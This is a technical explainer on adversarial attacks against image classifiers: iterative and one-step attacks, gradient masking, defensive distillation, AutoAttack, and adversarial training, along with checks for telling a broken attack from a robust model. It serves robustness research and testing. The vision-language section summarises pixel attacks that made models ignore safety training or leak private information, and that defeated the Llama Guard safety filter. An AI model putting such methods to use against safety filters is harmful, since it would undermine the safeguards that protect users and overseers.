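Both attacks fooled several Inception networks, so their success does not depend on one badly trained network. In a separate test with 1,000 photographs at ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues attacked two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third version with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. The basic iterative method produced error rates of 78%, 79%, 74% and 73%, respectively, while the least-likely-class method reached 99% or 100% on all four.

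For their camera experiments, Kurakin and colleagues drew a new random set of 102 photographs for each attack and budget, and one of these small samples doesn't fit the pattern. Before printing, the basic iterative method left 28.4% correct at ε = 16 and 26.5% at ε = 8, but only 12.7% at ε = 4. If the true rate at ε = 4 were 28.1%, as in the companion paper, a sample that low would turn up less than once in a thousand draws. Kurakin and colleagues don't comment on this result.

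### Later tests on Inception v3

Carlini and Wagner's version of the attack fooled Inception v3 on every photograph they tried, though ε could be as large as necessary. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) provide a closer comparison in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, where they fixed ε at 16 and ran 10 iterations. They used 1,000 photographs that all seven networks in their study classified correctly. The table shows the share of these photographs that the attacked network misclassified under each untargeted attack.

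| Network | FGSM | Basic iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

The iterative attack thus made Inception v3 misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly, whereas the 2016 version did so for about two thirds of them. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) also reports a 100% success rate for the basic iterative method on this network.

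The step size doesn't explain the difference. Dong and colleagues mostly used steps of ε/10, or 1.6 at this budget, but they also ran the attack with the original step of 1 and budgets from 1 to 40, and its success rate again soon reached 100%. Ten iterations were enough in their main test, so the original 20 should have been too.

FGSM was also weaker in the 2016 results than in Dong and colleagues' test, where it succeeded on 72.3% of photographs. Kurakin and colleagues report a 65% error rate for FGSM on Inception v3 at ε = 16, but the network misclassified about 22% of photographs without an attack, so FGSM overturned about 55% of its correct predictions. Dong and colleagues' photographs were, if anything, probably harder to attack, because seven networks had all classified them correctly.

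The targeted attack, by contrast, gave nearly the same result when other researchers ran it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used the one-step least-likely-class method on 10,000 random test photographs, with almost the same limit on the size of the perturbation. The undefended Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of them, compared with 70.5% in the companion paper (reported as 29.5% accuracy). The networks in the two studies therefore seem about equally vulnerable. The results differ for attacks that push away from the correct class, so the cause may lie in the loss for that class.

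### Did some images have no gradient?

At ε = 16, the basic iterative method left the correct class in first place for 25.9% of the photographs and in second to fifth place for only 2.9%. By comparison, the correct class is in second to fifth place for 15.8% of clean photographs and for 27.7% after the one-step least-likely-class attack. The basic iterative method thus nearly always either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place. This suggests that it didn't fail merely because it ran out of budget, which would probably have left the correct class just below first place for many photographs.

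This split would occur if the network were so confident in the correct class that the computer rounded the untargeted attack's tiny gradient to zero. That attack would then leave the image unchanged, however large a perturbation was allowed. The least-likely-class method would still work, because its gradient would be of ordinary size.

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) tested face-recognition networks with ε = 8 and ten steps of 2. Some of the networks had been trained on "negatively smoothed" labels, which reward a network for becoming ever more confident. On one of these, a ResNeXt-50, the untargeted basic iterative method succeeded 11.1% of the time, while the same method aimed at a random class reached that class 99.7% of the time. Across all six such networks, the untargeted rate ranged from 11% to 68% and the targeted rate from 69% to 99.7%.

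The targeted results show that almost every photograph had an adversarial example within the budget. The untargeted attack failed to find these examples, so the paper is wrong to interpret its low rates as robustness. The 11.1% may include most of the 7.6% of photographs that the network had misclassified before the attack.

Inception v3's training works in the opposite direction, which is the main difficulty with this explanation. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the network is by default trained with ordinary label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. If s is the amount of smoothing and K the number of classes, the training label becomes

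q(k) = (1 − s)·1[k = y] + s/K

The standard recipe for Inception v3 uses s = 0.1. With 1,000 classes, this trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001, which puts the correct logit about 9.1 above the rest. The derivative with respect to the correct logit would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic only if that logit were about 17 above the runner-up. That could happen on a few photographs, but it is very unlikely to happen on a third of those the network classifies correctly.

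Experiments on label smoothing are also evidence against zero gradients as the explanation. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, the untargeted basic iterative method succeeded on 100% of photographs for all six networks trained with s = 0.1. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary smoothing can defeat PGD without making a network robust, but on CIFAR-10 the effect became marked only when s exceeded 0.3 and was strongest at 0.9.

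Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 0.10 on an undefended Inception v3, compared with 0.17 on an adversarially trained one. The gradient was therefore not zero everywhere, but with that average it could still have been zero on a quarter of the photographs.

### A smoothed loss in the attack

Label smoothing could have caused the plateau in another way, if the attack code used the smoothed training loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to each logit is p(k) − q(k), where q(k) is the smoothed label instead of the usual 1 or 0.

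If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the derivative of the plain loss with respect to the correct class's logit is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so a step that raises the loss lowers that logit. With the smoothed loss, the derivative is 0.95 − 0.9001 = +0.0499, so the attack raises the logit and makes the network more certain of the right answer. When the probability is below 0.9001, the derivative of the smoothed loss is negative and the attack lowers the logit as intended.

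This would split the photographs into two groups, roughly as the top-1 and top-5 figures do, and a larger budget would not help much with the first group. It would also weaken FGSM. The smoothing would barely affect the least-likely-class attacks, since the derivative for the target's logit would be about −0.9 instead of −1. About a third of the correctly classified photographs would need to start with a probability above 0.9001, which is plausible for a network trained toward that value.

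The later attacks that succeeded used the plain loss. Dong and colleagues define their loss with a label of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly resizes the image but keeps the original step size and iteration rule. Its code in *attack.py* computes the cross-entropy without smoothing.

There is direct evidence against the idea, though. In the paper that introduced the iterative attacks, Kurakin and colleagues define the loss as −log p(y|X), without smoothing. The documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a library to which Goodfellow and Kurakin contributed, also states that the original attack used "hard labels" and "no label smoothing". Only the companion paper leaves room for doubt, because it describes J as the cost function used to train the model. The idea could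 be right only if the code behind both papers differed from the first paper's formula.

Neither paper explains the plateau. The smoothed loss may cause it, an inference that fits most of the numbers, but the cause remains unknown. Running the attack with both losses on the same Inception v3 model would show whether smoothing can produce the plateau.

Anyone who builds an attack from existing training code should in any case check whether the training loss includes smoothing, which may be on by default. The 2016 accuracy of about 26% is also a poor benchmark for the basic iterative method. A new attack that leaves 10% of photographs correctly classified would look like a large improvement on that figure, but it would do much worse than the ordinary iterative attack did in Dong and colleagues' test.

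### What to expect from an undefended model now

Recent results match those of the later tests. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, using ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The basic iterative method succeeded on 99.6% of them and FGSM on 49.2%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, raised the iterative result to 99.9%. Fourteen other variants tested scored between 97.5% and 100%, so newer methods offer almost no advantage when the only goal is to fool a known, undefended network.

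Iterative attacks have an advantage over FGSM because they recompute the gradient at each step. Tramèr and colleagues compared the changes that one-step and iterative attacks made to images on Inception v3 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The one-step least-likely-class attack also reached only about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached.

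Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report similar numbers for medical images. Averaged over seven networks and budgets from 2 to 32, their individual iterative attacks had white-box success rates of at least 97.7%, and FGSM reached 91.5%. These figures are much weaker evidence because the success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, even if the network had already misclassified the image. The networks were trained on ImageNet's classes and not on the medical ones, so they probably misclassified most of the images before any attack.

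The table gives reasonable expectations for an undefended network, counting only photographs that it classifies correctly at first.

| Attack | Budget | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ImageNet | 16 | About 50–75% misclassified |
| Basic iterative, at least 10 steps | 8 or 16 | 98–100% misclassified |
| Iterative least-likely class, ImageNet | 8 | About 98% misclassified |
| Iterative least-likely class, ImageNet | 16 | About 99% misclassified |

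The range for the basic iterative method comes from ImageNet networks at ε = 16 and face-recognition networks at ε = 8. At ε = 8, *Be Careful What You Smooth For* reports a 100% success rate against all twelve face-recognition networks trained with ordinary or no label smoothing. When the attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, the rate was at least 99.9% without smoothing and between 86% and 99.9% with label smoothing of s = 0.1.

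There is less evidence for budgets of 2 or 4. The least-likely-class method overturned 93% of correct predictions at ε = 4 in 2016, and a working untargeted attack should do at least as well, given enough steps. The original rule allows only two or three steps at ε = 2, so a low success rate there may mean that the attack stopped too soon. At ε = 8 or 16, a success rate well below 98% on an ordinary undefended network is more likely due to a mistake in the attack code than to an unusually robust network.

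## Telling a failed attack from a robust classifier

If a classifier still labels an image correctly after an attack, we know only that this attack failed. A better attack might succeed within the same perturbation limit, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defence's designer has to show that no attack works, while one working attack is enough to break it. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust because attacks could not use their gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

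Most failures have a symptom that a tester can look for.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | The loss is still rising at the end, or another step size does better | More steps, several step sizes |
| The code returns the last image | An earlier image in the run fooled the model | Keep the best image |
| Gradients rounded to zero | The attack returns the image unchanged | A loss on the logits, or smaller logits |
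| Preprocessing without a usable gradient | Zero gradients, or images that fool only the model without the preprocessing | An approximate gradient |
| Random preprocessing | The same image gets a different loss each time | Gradients averaged over many random draws |
| Wrong label | Clean accuracy near zero in the attack script | Correct the class numbering |
| Wrong pixel scale | The largest measured change differs from ε | Convert ε |

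### Steps, labels and scales

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the tests of several published defences on 100 images each. One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, had an accuracy of 48% after 10 steps of PGD and 0% after 100 steps.

The simplest way to check whether an attack has run for too few iterations is to double the number and see whether it succeeds more often. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend this test in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and say that white-box attacks at ε = 8 with steps of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Kurakin and colleagues' rule allows 10 at the same ε. A tester has little reason to run so few, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

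Doubling the iterations doesn't help an attack that is stuck in a cycle. In the two-pixel example, one run with a step size of 1 alternated between the same two points, and it would still be doing so after 10,000 iterations. Croce and Hein saw a milder version of this problem on real networks when they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss tended to level off below the value a better attack reached. The tester therefore has to vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

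Pintor and colleagues automate the convergence check by recording the best loss so far at each iteration. Their software reports that the attack has not converged if the last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement. An attack whose loss rises by 5 over the whole run and by 0.2 in the last 10 iterations would fail this check, since 0.2 is 4% of 5.

They also found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Against a defence that randomly transforms its input, this happened for 33% of the images.

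Wrong labels can reverse an attack. Suppose the dataset and the model number their classes differently, so the code labels a husky as an airliner. Raising the loss for "airliner" lowers the airliner score and raises the husky score, which makes the model more certain of the right answer. If the script compares predictions with the same wrong labels, it reports nearly 100% success. Measuring clean accuracy with the attack script's labels exposes the error.

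Scale errors usually come from preprocessing. If the code divides pixel values on the 0–1 scale by 0.25 and then applies ε = 8/255 to the result, the image changes by at most 2 brightness steps instead of 8. Converting the finished image back to the 0–255 scale and measuring the largest difference in pixel values from the original will reveal this error.

Running the same code on an ordinary undefended network, where the basic iterative method should almost always succeed, tests all of these settings together.

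### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a prominent defence that appeared to work because computers round small numbers to zero. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner explained the result and broke the defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

The method uses a softmax with a temperature T:

p(k|X) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

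A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Training and use then take four steps:

1. Train a first network with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft" labels. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these soft labels, again at temperature T.
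4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The change of temperature in the last step causes the problem. During training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times as large to reach the same probabilities. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

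The toy classifier's logits for the husky photograph were 4 for husky, 2 for malamute and −1 for airliner. Multiplying them by 100 gives 400, 200 and −100, and lowers the probability of malamute from 0.118 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for malamute and airliner and exactly 1 for husky. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, p(k) − q(k), are then all zero, and so the gradient at every pixel is zero too. Because the sign of zero is zero, the attack returns the original photograph no matter how many iterations it runs.

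Smaller logits can cause a subtler error. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, its derivative rounds to zero, while the derivatives for the wrong classes stay nonzero until the lead reaches about 100 at most. Between those leads, the attack still raises the runner-up's score but ignores the effect on the correct class. Suppose the correct class is husky, the runner-up is malamute, and brightening a pixel raises their logits by 0.9 and 0.5. The attack should darken the pixel, but without the husky term it brightens it. Because the step uses only the sign, the image still changes by the full amount, which hides the error.

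Carlini and Wagner's remedy was to compute the loss from the logits, without a softmax. For a target class t, their attack lowers

max(z_k for k ≠ t) − z_t

until it falls below zero, at which point the model predicts t. The derivative is +1 for the leading rival and −1 for the target, however large the logits are. With this loss, their attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no relation between the temperature and the size of the change needed (a correlation of −0.05).

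They conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That fits their MNIST results, where the average maximum-norm change for a random target rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.013 to 0.023, a larger increase than the paper's wording suggests. But 0.023 is still only about 6 brightness steps.

The other remedy is to divide the logits by T again before the softmax. This restored the L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An older attack that changes a few pixels at a time failed even when it used the logits, because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes that had no chance of being predicted.

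A targeted attack still gets a gradient of ordinary size if the code computes the cross-entropy directly from the logits, but not if the code computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm, because the probabilities have already been rounded by then.

The same failure has turned up in later defences. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Auto-PGD, their improved version of PGD, reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% with a targeted loss on logit differences. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

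The ratio loss in AutoAttack, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, also has an untargeted form:

−(z_y − max(z_k for k ≠ y)) / (z_{π₁} − z_{π₃})

where z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the highest and third-highest logits. For the husky photograph this is −(4 − 2)/(4 + 1) = −0.4.

Pintor and colleagues' tests show how much the choice of loss matters. A distilled network kept 95% accuracy under the original attack and 99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so Auto-PGD's better step-size rule did not help. Accuracy fell to 1% under PGD with a loss computed from the logits, and to 0% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. But the ratio loss can also fail. One defence gave almost equal scores to all classes for unusual images, which made the ratio's denominator tiny. That model's accuracy was 20% under the ratio loss but 2% under cross-entropy, so it is worth running both.

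### Gradient masking and preprocessing

Distillation is one example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Training on one-step attacks can also cause it. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable. They describe three kinds: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on chance, and gradients that shrink or explode over a very long computation.

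Missing gradients often come from preprocessing. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack can get around this because the rounded image g(X) is close to X. It runs the forward pass with the real rounding and, in the backward pass, treats the rounding as if it had done nothing:

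∇_X f(g(X)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(X)

Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) approximates the preprocessing only on the backward pass. This makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The forward pass has to keep the real preprocessing. When they used the approximation on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

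"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. An earlier attack, designed specifically for the encoding, left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the earlier attack left 80% accuracy and BPDA left 30%. The original tests had already given reason to doubt the 80% white-box result, because adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy further, to 67%.

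If a model randomly preprocesses each image, for example by resizing it, one gradient shows how to fool it at only one size. The attacker can instead compute the gradient for many random sizes and follow the average, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. One such defence, for Inception v3, had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under its designers' strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues' averaged attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if the model got it wrong in all ten trials.

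Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice at one value to check whether randomness is hiding a bug. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working correctly. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back.

Some researchers test a defence by attacking the model without its preprocessing and then feeding the resulting images to the full system. Pintor and colleagues repeated such a test on a model protected by JPEG compression and measured 74% accuracy. An attack that included an approximation of the compression reduced accuracy to 1%.

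### A checklist and its reasons

Athalye and colleagues, and later Carlini and colleagues, list signs that an attack is failing because of its own flaws, not because the classifier is robust. The most useful checks follow from simple logic.

- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as ε grows. At half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. If accuracy levels off above chance, the attack is stuck.
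- Iterating should beat a single step, because extra gradients give the attack more information. When the single step wins, the iterative attack has probably stopped at a local peak or has a bug.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since the attacker knows strictly more. The comparison should also be made image by image, because equal averages can hide many images that only the black-box attack fools.
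- Random noise should not find adversarial examples that gradients miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random samples within the budget.
- More steps and more random starts should change little. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 starting points have proved effective.

The 2016 plateau in the basic iterative method's results would have failed the first check.

Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks. For example, running both the basic iterative method and PGD is less useful than running one of them alongside a different kind of attack.

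Pintor and colleagues suggest testing for zero gradients and randomness on ten images first, because these problems make a full run worthless. After the full run, they check for successful adversarial images that the attack discarded, optimisation that stopped too early, and images that fool only a substitute model. If the attack still fails, they remove the limit on perturbation size and try again on ten images. The table shows the accuracy they measured before and after fixing the problems.

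| Defence | Main problem with the original test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 1% |
| Units that keep only the largest values | Erratic gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Randomness | 32% | 0% |
| Group of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of altered images | Steps proportional to tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
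| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Extra "reject" class | Steps proportional to tiny gradients | 75% | 3% |

As a control, they attacked an adversarially trained model with 100 steps of PGD. The model kept 48% accuracy, and none of their indicators showed a problem.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as a sufficient test. The signs miss some cases of masking, which matters particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

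A failed check doesn't prove that a defence is worthless. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, a black-box attack left 88.6% accuracy, while the best gradient attacks in the same test left 90.6%. The gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the model kept most of its robustness. Pintor and colleagues also tested six models from recent papers, most of them listed on RobustBench. For every model, the attack failed on at least one image in ten even with no limit on perturbation size, and they call these evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack can get stuck far from the original image, but not how many adversarial examples the tests missed at ε = 8.

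The checks are most useful when studies disagree. Earlier papers had contradicted each other on whether very large networks are easier or harder to fool. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with PGD and a second set of attacks, and applied Pintor and colleagues' indicators. The larger networks were more robust, and the indicators gave no sign that a known attack failure explained the result.

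### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve them. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after about 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the attack explores widely at first and can reduce the step more often later.

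The step is halved if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means 16 or fewer out of 22.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, the attack goes back to the best image so far. This rule would end the cycle in the two-pixel example, where only every second step raised the loss. At ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 and can shrink to about 0.06 after eight halvings.

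Each update also includes momentum. The attack computes an ordinary signed step with clipping, moves 75% of the way to the resulting point, adds 25% of its previous movement and clips again.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks. They ran fixed-step PGD with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack the same number of iterations. The table shows the models' average accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. The last column gives the number of models on which Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions.

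| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Auto-PGD best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Ratio of logit differences | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD's step-size rule lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by four or five. So a tester with an existing fixed-step attack would gain more from changing the loss than from changing the step-size rule. Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on models with masked gradients, where the very large fixed step of 2ε worked best.

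AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, in a single run.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, aimed at nine classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

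Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, and for all but one it found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in a test that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

When one of the four attacks fails, another can succeed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 model with 89.5% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss left it with 0%. On another, FAB failed on every correctly classified image and the two versions of Auto-PGD left 40% and 32% accuracy, but Square Attack left 20%. Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss was the most reliable of the four, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best attack did.

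On a model with usable gradients, a plain iterative attack can give an accuracy close to what a stronger attack finds. The published accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 47.0%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.0%. By contrast, one defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Fixed-step results are a reasonable estimate for some adversarially trained models and badly misleading for others, and you can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

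Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test because it doesn't adapt to the defence. For the JPEG-protected model, Pintor and colleagues could only run Auto-PGD on the unprotected network and transfer the resulting images to the protected one. The protected model kept 51% or 70% accuracy on these images, depending on the loss function, compared with 1% under the attack that took the compression into account.

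The RobustBench leaderboard flags an entry when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 model kept 59.5% accuracy at ε = 8, and an ImageNet model kept 27.6% at ε = 4. These figures are a historical baseline, so a new result should be compared with the current leaderboard entry for the same dataset, norm and budget.

*AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, giving each attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. Its score measures how close an attack comes to the best known solution. Only a few attacks outperformed the rest, and bugs kept many others from finding better solutions or from running at all. When an attack fails, it therefore makes sense to try a second implementation before concluding that the classifier is robust.

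### Attacks on vision-language models

Researchers now run the same attacks on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The answer consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability for each. The loss for an answer a₁ … a_n to a question Q is

J = −Σ log p(aᵢ | X, Q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

An untargeted attack changes the pixels to raise this loss for the correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers it for a text the attacker chose. The signed steps and the clipping stay the same.

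In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 128 | ε = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
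| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was more robust than LLaVA, because its accuracy fell less. The checklist suggests that the attack was weak instead. At ε = 255 an attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been guessable from the question alone, and the scoring accepted partial matches. But neither explains why Llama 3.2 Vision did better at ε = 128 than at ε = 8, when the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows.

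Several of the settings may explain the result. The attack used only 5 iterations at ε = 2 and 30 at ε = 255. The models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds to zero many small gradients that 32-bit arithmetic would keep. The loss, as written in the paper, depends on the image and the question but not the correct answer, so the attack may have been increasing the wrong quantity. Llama 3.2 Vision's clean score was also far below the 75.2% reported by its developer, Meta, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their prompts and other settings.

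Fox and colleagues review earlier attacks that did far more with small changes. One team used targeted PGD to make an earlier LLaVA model produce chosen text, reveal private information or ignore its safety training, with success rates above 80% and budgets between 1 and 64. Another manipulated OpenFlamingo's captions at ε = 1. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter for harmful content, PGD at ε = 8 raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%.

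## Using the attacks to train a more robust classifier

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against a network as it learns and trains the network to classify them correctly. One-step attacks are fast enough for this but weaker than iterative attacks, which are slow. Much of the research since 2016 has tried to match the robustness of training on iterative attacks with about as much computation as training on one-step attacks.

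### The ImageNet procedure

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a network as large as Inception v3 on ImageNet. Each update of the weights takes four steps:

1. Load a batch of 32 clean images.
2. Attack 16 of them with the one-step least-likely-class method, using a separate random budget ε for each.
3. Put the 16 attacked images in place of their originals, with the correct labels.
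4. Update the weights on the mixed batch.

The loss for the batch is

Loss = (Σ J(clean images) + 0.3·Σ J(attacked images)) / (16 + 0.3·16)

so the attacked images carry 4.8 of 20.8 units of weight, or 23%. With all 32 images attacked, accuracy under attack at ε = 16 was almost the same as with 16 (75.8% against 75.4%), but clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.3%. With only 4 attacked images, accuracy under attack was 65.8%.

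Randomizing ε matters because networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks at that ε. Kurakin and colleagues drew ε from the absolute values of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, truncated at 16, so half of the training images had an ε below about 5. Training ran on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32, for about 150,000 updates.

They also compared several ways of making the training images and tested most of the resulting networks with FGSM at ε = 16. Training on images made by stepping towards a random class or the least-likely class gave about 72% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. Training on random noise gave 32–33%, which is worse than ordinary training.

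The table shows how the final network did against three attacks.

| Attack in the test | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
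| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 by 44 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points, but it raised accuracy against the iterative version of the same attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. The one-step results also suggest a problem, since accuracy was slightly higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, and a larger ε should never weaken a working attack.

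Adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of a deeper network, with two extra Inception blocks, by only 0.6 points, and the network's accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16 was 74.4%. Wider networks also resisted one-step attacks better, but none came close to resisting the iterative ones.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried adding iterative examples to the training batches. This took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean images and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

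### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked images at ε = 16. The attack, which is meant to cause errors, must therefore have corrected the network's classification of at least 10.4% of the images, or 5,200 of the 50,000. When they used the one-step least-likely-class method for both, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones.

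FGSM reveals the true label because the label is part of its formula, ε·sign(∇_X J(X, y)). Suppose a photograph shows a dog that could be a husky or a malamute, and the network gives every other class a probability near zero. If the label is husky, FGSM adds a pattern that raises the malamute score relative to the husky score. If the label is malamute, the gradient has the opposite sign everywhere, so FGSM adds the negative of that pattern. A network that has learned to recognise the two patterns can infer the label from the attack even when the dog is ambiguous. The patterns also depend on the network's weights, so training can make them easier to recognise.

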